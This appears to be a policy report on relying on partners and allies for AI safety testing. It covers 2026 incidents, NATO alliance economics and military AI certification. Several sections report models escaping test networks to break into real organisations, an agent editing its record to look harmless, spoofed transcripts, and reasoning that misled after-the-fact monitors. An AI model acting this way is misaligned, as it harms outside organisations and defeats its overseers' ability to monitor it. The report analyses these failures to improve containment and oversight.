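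Extra tests can still be worthwhile, and the labs did learn from these failures. Anthropic has added a faulty exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. It also checked its new monitors against the incidents. The monitors that block actions live caught such behaviour reliably, but the ones that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. However, Anthropic learned this from incidents that harmed organisations that had never agreed to take part. Moral hazard is most likely in this situation, because those organisations bore a large share of the harm but had no say in how carefully anyone sealed the network.

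### Break-ins through a partner

Delegation is more clearly the cause when an intruder reaches a model through a partner. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public list of AI incidents. *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an entry from April, reports that unauthorised users gained access to the restricted model through a third-party contractor. An AI system wrote the summary, and the entry describes no actual harm, so it is weak evidence of how serious the breach was, but it does illustrate a kind of exposure that grows with every additional site.

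Attackers also target testers. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole one of its API keys (codes that let software use a model). The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the intruders saw nothing sensitive in either incident. The theft would have been far more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off. A lab can limit this risk by giving each tester a key that works only for a few weeks or only from the tester's own machines.

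### Why the counts aren't comparable rates

The table gives crude estimates of how often tests go wrong in-house and with partners, made by simply dividing the numbers published in these reports. The last row comes from METR's review of the Hugging Face incident, as summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

| Account | Counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
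| Anthropic, July report | 6 runs that broke into a real organisation | 141,006 runs that could have had internet access | 0.004% |
| Irregular | Incidents in which models left the exercise | Advanced simulations (number not given) | under 0.01% |
| AISI | 10 runs with unsanctioned actions | 122 runs | 8.2% |
| noze, on OpenAI | About 700 agents that joined the attack | About 1,200 agents | about 58% |

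AISI's share is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but this ratio doesn't measure their relative carelessness, because Anthropic counted only runs that ended in a break-in, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI reported no break-in at a real organisation, so its count by Anthropic's standard might be zero.

The denominators differ just as much. AISI switched the internet on for the whole exercise. Anthropic's 141,006 runs include every run in which a model could have got online, but Anthropic doesn't say how many had an open connection. If only 1,000 did, for example, the share would rise from 0.004% to 0.6%. The models and tasks also varied. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, so a tester's rate depends heavily on which model it tests.

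Runs in the same exercise weren't independent either. Some of AISI's agents used what earlier ones had left behind, and OpenAI's 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The attack, which 700 of those agents joined, is better counted as one large failure than as 700 separate ones. Counting labs' disclosures can also mislead, because several of them trace back to the same scenario at Irregular.

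The totals also depend on how thoroughly each organisation searched. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed an incident. Other testers may have had similar failures but not looked for them, or found them and not reported them. To compare delegated with in-house testing, someone would have to run the same models on the same tasks in both settings, record every run with an open connection, and search all the transcripts for the same kinds of action.

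### METR's reviews

OpenAI brought in the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check what the models had done on the affected networks. METR's investigators spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August. They concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to work out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

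According to noze's summary, METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined had been spoofed, meaning they didn't faithfully record what had happened. This matters for the other cases because Anthropic based its counts on transcripts and AISI relied heavily on them. Anthropic says its models never tried to conceal evidence, but at AISI an agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. Reviewers should compare transcripts with network logs, which are harder for a model to falsify if it can't reach the system that keeps them.

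METR's agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents. It runs for an initial eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information with METR. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. Its 5 November report on Anthropic came from a separate investigation into how much AI accelerates the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

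AISI also intended to have METR review its incident, and in August the two were still discussing the scope. On 23 October, AISI published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the supply-chain attack. AISI knows the exercise better than anyone, but it also designed the exercise, so its analysis does not replace an independent review.

If all three reviews go ahead, a single small nonprofit, METR, will have investigated the most serious testing failures at two leading labs and the best-known government institute. METR will then be able to compare the cases better than any of those organisations could. But if its methods overlook a problem in one case, they may overlook it in all three. OpenAI reduced this risk by also bringing in Redwood Research and CrowdStrike.

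## Dependence on an ally: the 2026 dispute over British access to US models

A partner can only test the models it receives, however carefully it contains them. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Britain and the United States share intelligence through Five Eyes, and their institutes have tested models together since 2024. If even these two can't rely on each other for safety tests, other pairs of states will probably find it harder to do so.

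### From the June order to the October reversal

In the spring, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

In June, the US government placed an export control order on Anthropic, and the company withdrew its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Business Standard describes the order as a ban on releasing them to any foreign national. When the House of Lords discussed the order on 16 June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a minister said that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release. The next speaker replied that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes. The United States lifted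 the controls on Fable 5 in July. By the end of that month AISI was running Mythos 5 in its own exercises, so the order can't have kept the institute from that model for long, if at all.

The White House then became more involved in deciding who could use new models. Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that it had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in writing that this was "not our preferred long term model". An executive order that month had promised a voluntary process in which labs would show the government their models 30 days before a broader release. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI's executives said that this process did not exist yet.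 CNBC's sources said that by August, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their strongest models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* adds that the White House called participation voluntary, which the sources disputed.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The Indian Express reported that the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation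 outside the United States had the model. Anthropic didn't publicly explain why it withheld access.

Politico reported the White House request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the reversal. He credited a recent summit with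 King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the gap between the two newspaper reports. Nobody has published the date of the request. If the interruption began with Mythos 5.1, it lasted about 40 days.

| Model | Date (2026) | Did AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Yes |
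| Claude Fable 5 | June | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | Tests under way by 12 October, with access still restricted |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Yes |

Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence of the reversal, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence, at least for OpenAI. It's less clear whether Anthropic has resumed sharing models before release. Narayan didn't name all the models under test, and AISI's December results cover only OpenAI's models, though it plans to test other companies' models the same way.

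### Whose risk each side wanted to reduce

A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the request: the developers were "American companies", and the government wanted to review new models and secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

The second reason has some merit. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is most dangerous to people who haven't fixed them yet, and every extra site that holds the model adds exposure. AISI's own incident in July would have been a good argument for caution, although the official doesn't seem to have cited it.

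But securing American systems first mainly reduces American risk. Whether anyone else benefits depends on what the agencies do with their findings. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Suppose an American agency had found those flaws during an early review. Everyone could have installed the repair if the agency had told PHP's maintainers. If it had only protected federal websites, British hospitals would have been no safer and would have lost the warning that a test by AISI might have given them.

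The British government answered that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country can tackle them alone. This is an argument about total risk, and new evidence for it emerged in the week of the request, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Reviewers trying to secure American systems might have had no reason to look for that danger.

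Still, the British argument doesn't show that Britain in particular should do the testing. If risks cross borders, a thorough American test protects Britain too, provided the results are shared or lead to a safer model. Britain also has its own reasons to want the role. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, presents the country as an "honest broker" in AI, and much of that claim's credibility comes from early access to American models.

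The timing of the release matters as much as the order of the tests. If a developer waits for both reviews, letting the Americans go first only delays the release. But Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover them. If so, customers were using the models while AISI waited for its pre-release versions, and the delay removed a check without keeping the models away from attackers. AISI could have tested the public versions, but only with the safeguards on, and the developers could have fixed any flaw only after launch.

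### What Britain and the developers stand to lose

AISI depends on developers' goodwill, and the dispute showed that goodwill isn't enough. A third party, the US government, interrupted the work, and a better contract between OpenAI and AISI would hardly have prevented that.

The interruption also weakens a promise that OpenAI and Anthropic have made to Britain. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, their representatives told a parliamentary committee how they would respond if AISI or a British intelligence agency warned them about a dangerous model. OpenAI said it could stop the training or release of a model it controlled, and Anthropic said it would withdraw a model if given convincing evidence. Both added that they don't always control models that other firms host. While access is stopped, AISI will struggle to produce convincing evidence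 about models it hasn't seen.

American developers lose an experienced tester when AISI can't access their models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The gap is probably smaller than their budgets suggest, because CAISI can draw on other American agencies. Still, AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra revealed a kind of rule-breaking that OpenAI's broad comparison hadn't, and Anthropic had no such test from AISI before it released Mythos 5.1.

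The two sides don't depend on each other equally, which helps explain why a British minister had to lobby for access. A developer that loses AISI can still turn to CAISI, METR, Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio. Britain has no major AI developer of its own and can't get comparable models from another ally.

The loss in September was only partial, because AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. De Zoete told the committee that the institute could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". This is a reasonable defence for capability tests. If GPT-6 Astra can break into a well-protected network, British defenders should prepare for similar attacks, whichever company's model the attackers use. The defence is weaker for safeguards and behaviour, which differ between developers. In AISI's July exercise, Mythos 5 overstepped far more often than GPT-5.6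 Sol, so tests of an OpenAI model are weak evidence of how Mythos 5.1 would behave. The EU's cybersecurity agency also lacked Mythos 5.1, though it began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks.

Observers disagreed about whether this was an exception. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change called it "just the start" and thought any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years was "unserious". He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so it may see foreign institutes that depend on early access as trying to govern American technology from abroad. Access came back within weeks, which counts somewhat against him. But events since then also fit his account of the motive, and a government that reversed its position once can do so again. Narayan, when pressed on how long the arrangement would last, admitted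 that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

### Do allied agencies look for the same dangers?

Even with secure access, a state that relies on an ally's tests needs to know what the ally is testing for. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gave the institute a new team to study the use of AI for crime (GovInsider, *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*). Months later, the American institute became CAISI, and its new aims included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies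 Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

Kraus sees the new names as part of a wider shift of attention away from AI's risks. The Group of Seven leading democracies, for example, issued a statement on AI in 2025 that never used the word "safety". He attributes much of this shift to the Trump administration, but also to industry lobbying and the fear of falling behind. He notes that France began opposing strict rules for general-purpose AI in 2023, before Trump's re-election. Canada has kept "safety" in its institute's name.

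The British change was smaller than the name suggests. As technology secretary, Kyle told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. AISI has continued to test for risks from the models themselves. In November 2026, Burnham told MPs that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute did drop some subjects, though, so a country that had been counting on it to study bias would now have to do so itself.

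American priorities differ more. CAISI's agreements with the developers concern national security, and the review process that the administration discussed with technology companies in August would cover only closed models, which their developers tightly control. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) contrasts these with the open models that Meta and Nvidia were developing. An ally that relied on this review would have no American check on open models, which anyone can download and alter. CAISI's task of resisting foreign regulation could also make it reluctant to publish findings that support such regulation, though there is no public evidence that it has withheld any.

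The two governments still share many aims. Both test AI models for cyberattacks and for help with biological weapons, and American agencies have published advice on AI agents that act without instructions. In October, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models.

Some difference in priorities is useful in a second tester, because the two testers are then less likely to miss the same dangers. But an ally with different priorities is a poor replacement, because nobody will test for the dangers that only the first agency cared about. The White House request would have caused the least harm if American agencies had run AISI's tests as well as their own, but there is no sign in the published accounts that anyone asked them to.

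### Does a security framing lower the bar?

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race with China lets developers and governments accept risks that they would reject in any other dangerous technology. Their argument rests on the idea of a risk threshold, the level above which a society has to act. Without an agreed threshold, they say, the people who build AI end up deciding how safe it needs to be.

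Khlaaf and West's main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the American atomic bomb and later helped found the study of technological risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He proposed this during a real arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and West conclude that a race does not justify lower standards, and that lower standards could harm national security itself, because an adversary can exploit unreliable AI in defence systems or power grids.

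They write mainly about the military use of AI, so their argument applies to the Anglo-American dispute only by extension, but it does identify a gap there. According to the published reports, the White House request settled who would test a model first but did not set a test result that would stop its release. A government could therefore gain access to a model and still have no standard for judging the results of its tests.

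Defenders of the security approach can reply that it has produced more testing in Washington. The Trump administration took office wanting rapid innovation with few restrictions. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the administration's testing agreements of May 2026 as a sharp change of course, made as officials grew concerned about the security implications of more powerful systems. A general appeal to safety would probably not have persuaded these officials.

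This reply answers the charge that a security framing leads to less testing, but not the charge about thresholds. AISI's work on loss of control wouldn't satisfy Khlaaf and West either, because they consider "existential" risks speculative and think that concern about them distracts from established safety engineering. Evidence since 2025 has weakened their case on this point, because models have repeatedly broken out of tests and attacked real organisations. Their demand that elected governments set a threshold in advance is still a good one, and meeting it would help allies too. If Britain and the United States agreed on which results should block a release, it would matter less which of them ran the test.

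### Hedges against losing access

The British government had been preparing for some loss of access before September. In April, it said in *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* that it would back more British AI companies and work more closely with other "middle powers". After the June order, Oxford researchers warned Parliament that Britain couldn't rely on access to the most advanced models, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. The researchers included Robert Trager, who co-authored several of the race models.

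The day after Narayan's speech, Britain and Canada renewed an AI partnership that dates from May 2024. They promised compatible standards, the exchange of sensitive reports, and regular discussions of new capabilities, emerging risks and test methods. These exchanges can improve both institutes' testing and help each learn of dangers the other has found. The partnership supplements the American relationship but would be a poor substitute for it. The exchanges can't replace American models, because the Cabinet Office announcement includes no promise of access to any model and Canada can't compel American developers any more than Britain can. The sensitive reports will also go through Five Eyes, to which the United States belongs.

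Britain is also spending more on testing. In October, the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a national laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Money for staff and equipment makes AISI more attractive as a partner, which may be its best protection, since a developer gives up more when it turns away a better tester. However, the new laboratory creates a further dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply it with model credits worth up to £200 million, according to Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. (Reid's article gives the sums in euros, but its conversion into dollars fits pounds.)

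Building models at home would reduce Britain's dependence on American ones, but it is the most expensive hedge against losing access. The minister who spoke in the Lords in June put British spending on sovereign AI at £1.6 billion, with £500 million going directly to British AI firms and £1.1 billion to a hardware plan. Even if those firms succeed, AISI would still need to test American models as long as people in Britain use them or attackers can use them against British networks. A British model would mainly give the country something to offer in return for access.

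Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making AISI less dependent on early access. Among other things, they want it to work on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They also hope that Inspect, AISI's free testing software, will become the industry standard. Several other national institutes and some American evaluators already use it, so other countries rely on Britain for this tool. A common tool makes results easier to compare and lowers costs for new testers, but a fault in it could lead all its users to overlook the same danger.

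Burnham wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November of that year. Officials and others who spoke to Politico described something like a "coalition of the willing" led by middle powers, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. But the compact would also need China and the United States to agree, and the American administration has so far resisted international regulation of AI.

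## Military alliances: burden-sharing, nuclear safeguards and tests of military AI

Military allies have depended on each other for protection much longer than AI institutes have depended on each other for tests. In the 1960s, many Americans complained that the smaller members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) were leaving the United States to pay for their defence. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argued that these members were following their national interests rather than behaving badly.

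### Who pays for a shared defence

In this argument, deterrence is a public good. Once NATO can defend Germany and France, also defending Belgium costs very little, so Belgium gains little by adding its own forces.

Olson and Zeckhauser imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose that alone, Big would buy 10 units of defence and Little would buy 4. Once they are allies, Big still buys 10, but Little buys none because it gets Big's 10 units free, which is more than it wanted. The split is less extreme in a more realistic version, because free protection leaves Little with spare money, some of which it spends on defence. But Big's share of the cost is still larger than its share of the benefits.

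The allies also buy too little defence. Suppose one more unit would cost 100 and would be worth 90 to Big and 40 to Little. It is worth 130 to the pair, but neither will buy it alone. If they had agreed that Big would pay 70% of the cost of every unit and Little 30%, both would want it.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across all 14, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. This was statistically significant but depended heavily on single countries. The correlation in their table falls to about 0.36 without the United States, which is no longer significant in so small a group, and rises to about 0.73 without Portugal. Portugal was poor but spent 7.7% because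 it was fighting to keep its colonies. Zeckhauser later cited this as an example of a force that offsets free-riding, since a country spends more when the spending also serves its own purposes.

NATO's depots, pipelines and other common infrastructure are more persuasive evidence because the allies paid for them differently, negotiating what percentage of each project every member would pay, much like the 70 to 30 split. The table shows how the burden changed, with shares calculated from Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960.

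| Country | Share of the 14 members' income | Share of military spending | Share of infrastructure costs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 8.8% | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Germany | 7.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Belgium | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

For infrastructure, the smaller economies tended to pay more relative to their income, with a rank correlation of −0.54. Cost-sharing probably wasn't the only reason, since the facilities were all in continental Europe, where they brought in foreign money and eventually became the host country's property.

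Later research has qualified the theory. Economists came to treat defence spending as producing several benefits, some for every ally and some only for the country that pays. A study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, summarised in PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances*, compared changes in members' military spending with their economic weight and found little evidence that small members free-ride. Most of those alliances probably had no member as dominant as the United States was in NATO. The share of income a country spends on defence is also a rough measure of its contribution, because some countries get more military strength for their money than others. Small allies may therefore free-ride when a much larger one would pay anyway, but they don't generally do so.

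### Which safety tasks resemble defence spending

Like deterrence, published alignment methods and published findings about dangerous models can benefit allies at no extra cost to the state that provides them. UK AISI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-protected network was as useful to Belgium as to Britain. A small state therefore has little reason to pay for such work if a larger one is already doing it.

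But the AI institutes' budgets don't fit the theory. The American economy is several times the size of the British one, yet CAISI's budget is much smaller than UK AISI's, even if help from other American agencies makes up some of the gap. Like Portugal, Britain has its own reasons to spend, because its institute gives it benefits that other countries don't get, such as early access to American models and influence in AI diplomacy.

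The comparison with defence also starts to fail for early access. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that small allies have a strong bargaining position, because a large ally can't credibly threaten to leave them undefended when their fall would help the common enemy. A large ally can withhold access to an unreleased model much more easily, because it loses fairly little by doing so, as the dispute of September 2026 showed.

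Other tasks resemble defence spending even less. A state can't free-ride on an ally for the security of the models it holds, because containment is closer to a weakest-link good. Tests in a country's own language mostly benefit people who speak it. In the 2025 joint exercise, some failures appeared only in Korean, which gives South Korea a good reason to pay for Korean tests whatever anyone else does.

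For the work that does resemble deterrence, allies could share costs as NATO does for infrastructure. Today each government pays for its own institute, so each counts only its own benefit when it decides whether to build another expensive test. If ten governments agreed to split the cost of every new simulated network in fixed percentages, a government with a 5% share would get the whole network for a twentieth of its cost, so more tests would be worth paying for. The governments would still have to decide whose dangers to test first, and an ally that disagreed with the choices might stop paying.

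### How the United States shared nuclear safeguards

States have also shared safety technology, sometimes with their enemies. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from working without the right code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons kept in Europe for NATO. Allied forces would have used some of these weapons in a war. The locks made the weapons harder to misuse and let the United States station them abroad without delegating the decision to use them.

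The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill millions of Americans. In the 1960s, American officials described the idea to Soviet counterparts and in public. Decades later, the United States was more guarded with much less threatening countries. When Chinese weapons scientists asked about the locks in the 1990s, it declined to help. After the attacks of September 2001, it gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its nuclear sites, but not the locks. However, it worked closely with Russia on warhead security after the Cold War.

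In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding proposes an explanation based on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. The early locks were simple enough that a competent weapons laboratory could build its own once it knew roughly how they worked, so the United States could help Soviet engineers without working alongside them. Later locks were more complex and sat deep inside the weapon. To help with those, engineers would have had to discuss how the weapon itself worked, and both sides would have risked revealing secrets. Ding argues that states accept that risk only if their scientists have already worked together long enough to trust each other.

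American and Russian scientists built up such relationships in the 1990s. American ties with China were weaker and mostly civilian. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) lists nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security as the fields in which the United States and China cooperated after their political opening in the early 1970s. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid accusations of Chinese espionage.

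Such ties can also weaken after producing results. In 2016, China and the United States jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing, but their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks. Unofficial experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. If Ding is right, such meetings are worth more than their immediate results, because they preserve some of the trust that a later transfer would need.

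With only a handful of cases, we can't separate the effect of tacit knowledge from the effects of other differences between them. International law restricts help with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan isn't one of the five nuclear-weapon states the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Pakistan also had a reason to refuse American locks, since they might have contained a hidden way for the United States to disable its weapons. A state could reasonably have the same worry if a foreign company offered it software to monitor its AI systems.

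### Does the explanation carry over to AI?

Delegating AI safety work reduces total risk when the work concerns the basics of containment. The main lesson of the Irregular incidents is to check that a test network is sealed before the first run, and a lab can learn this without visiting another lab. Ding's account implies that such advice should spread easily, even between parties that distrust each other.

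Evaluation takes more practice. Institutes in the joint exercise disagreed about some grades, and even AISI made mistakes when it built Zero Energy. A new institute could read every published guide and still not know why a model keeps failing a task, or when to suspect that the test is at fault. The international network's joint exercises let staff learn this from each other, much as shared laboratory work did for the nuclear scientists.

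Evaluation is also easier to share than a nuclear lock. Software can include some of its makers' expertise, so an institute that installs Inspect, AISI's testing tool, doesn't have to work out how to build one. A developer can also let outsiders test a model without showing them how it works, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for each other in 2025. Ding's explanation would be too pessimistic about such tests.

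The comparison with nuclear safeguards fits safeguards inside a model better than those outside it. To help a rival train reliable refusals, a lab's researchers might have to discuss how both companies train their models, which is some of the most valuable information the companies have.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), by the American think tank RAND, draws a similar lesson from the nuclear locks. It warns that technical help with safety could also advance China's AI capabilities, and suggests that cooperating on risk-management procedures or incident reporting may be safer. Both can do a lot of good without passing on much tacit knowledge.

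The explanation leaves out political permission. Trust between experts makes a difficult transfer possible, but a government can still forbid it. By Ding's standard, British testers and American developers had the relationships needed for sensitive work, yet the White House interrupted it.

### How allied forces test military AI

Armed forces mostly test and certify their own equipment. The January 2023 version of the US directive on autonomy in weapons requires realistic testing before a system enters service and further testing after it is changed. NATO has no authority to certify weapons for its members. Its *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) acknowledges that the allies develop their military capabilities almost entirely at the national level.

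NATO runs AI systems of its own. Its operations command uses Maven Smart System NATO, a platform that combines data from many sources for targeting and planning. According to The Brussels Times' *NATO taps AI firms to revolutionise decision-making for military operations*, NATO has chosen ten companies to build further tools that are expected to work with Maven. Each gets €100,000 and is due to demonstrate its tools by December 2026.

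NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to check such systems, with one expert nominated by each member. The board is meant to turn NATO's six principles for responsible AI, such as lawfulness and reliability, into practical guidance and a certification standard. It began drafting the standard in February 2023 and planned to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). NATO's founding document for the board describes a process standard, which covers how people develop and check a system, so a team could follow every step and still produce a system that mistakes tractors for tanks in snow. Project leaders in NATO assess their own compliance with the principles, and member states may ignore the board's guidance.

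Australia, Britain and the United States have run joint trials under AUKUS, their defence partnership. Britain's defence ministry reported that in the first AI trial, held in England in April 2023, the three countries used drones and ground vehicles together to find and track military targets. They retrained AI models during flight and exchanged models. A trial in Australia later that year tested how robotic vehicles coped with jamming and similar attacks. Exchanging models shows that one country's software can run on another's equipment, but it doesn't oblige either country to accept the other's judgement that the software is safe to use.

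Since 2025, NATO has also been building shared test sites called innovation ranges. According to NATO's list, Latvia's range specialises in drones and defences against them, the Dutch range specialises in shallow waters, and Finland and Sweden share responsibility for communications. In December 2025, participants in Finland worked on technologies including AI that supports military decisions, and on operations in Arctic conditions, according to Atlantic Council's *Innovation ranges* (2026). Much of the joint work concerns whether equipment from different countries works together. At an exercise in the Netherlands in May 2026, 40 companies from 11 allied countries tested whether their counter-drone systems did so, according to NCIA's *Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026).

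### Does one ally accept another's test?

An ally may accept another's results, but NATO's published plans don't require it to. The 2025 action plan asks allies to speed up the mutual recognition of certification standards "on a voluntary basis". The July 2026 summit text goes no further. In it, NATO (2026) promises to help new suppliers through the existing certification procedures but doesn't replace them with a common one. There is also no single standard that everyone could adopt. A white paper on trustworthy military AI by the European Defence Agency (2025) covers several separate initiatives, including an aviation working group and guidance for a European combat aircraft programme.

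The action plan lets allies rely on each other more in one respect. Under a voluntary partnership, a group of allies could jointly buy a product that one of their defence innovation bodies had selected in a competition, without holding another. Each buyer would still have to decide whether the product was safe for its own forces.

NATO's planned "innovation badge" comes closer to a shared test result. A product earns the badge by going through trials at an innovation range or another approved site. According to UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* (2026), a counter-drone system gets a score from one to ten for each use, such as protecting a convoy or a border. Observers from the other ranges attend the trials so that a score from Latvia means the same as one from Italy. A senior NATO official stressed that the badge is "not a certification", but it is meant to let countries buy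 a product without evaluating it from scratch, so in practice it could replace much of a buyer's own work.

Shared observers make scores easier to compare, though they can also spread a mistaken assumption to every range. The badge's treatment of updates matters more for AI. The badge applies only to the configuration tested in the trial, and significant changes reduce its validity. In the spring of 2026, members were still negotiating how large a change would have to be to count as significant and how often a company would have to return for testing. NATO expected to start a pilot in September. It is usually clear whether a change to a drone's casing is significant, but this is often unclear for an AI model, because a short round of retraining can change which objects the model confuses while the rest of the product stays the same.

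The allies also want to finish testing and integration within about 12 months of finding a promising product, and to get new technology into service within 24 months. Under the plan, they are to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks" in exchange for this speed. That could mean only wasting money on some purchases. But a badge may also make a commander willing to use a system earlier or in more dangerous situations, which would be risk compensation.

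### A borrowed test

A hypothetical northern ally tests a system for recognising military vehicles from the air. Over forest and snow, it flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. A southern ally with dry, built-up terrain buys the system because of this result. On the northern range, 200 of every 1,000 vehicles were military, but in the south only 20 are, because the roads are full of ordinary traffic.

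| Situation, per 1,000 vehicles | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Northern test | 190 of 200 | 16 of 800 | 92% |
| South, if the system is just as accurate | 19 of 20 | about 20 of 980 | 49% |
| South, if it flags 80% of military and 6% of civilian vehicles | 16 of 20 | about 59 of 980 | 21% |

In the second row, the system works as well as it did in the test, yet half of its alerts are now wrong. The southern ally could have calculated this before it bought anything if it had had the error rates, but a score of eight out of ten would not have been enough.

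The third row can't be worked out from the northern results. Dust, heat and unfamiliar lorries may make a system trained on other images less accurate, and only a test with southern data can measure the effect.

Rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may use force, also affect how dangerous the errors are. If northern crews have to confirm each alert with a second sensor, most false alerts only delay them. The same errors can kill civilians if southern crews may fire on an alert alone when they are under attack. Even an honest and careful northern test could have missed this danger, because its crews worked under different rules.

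| Risk | Covered by the northern test? |
|---|---|
| Crashes and lost data links | Largely, if the hardware and software are identical |
| Jamming | Only the kinds tried on the range |
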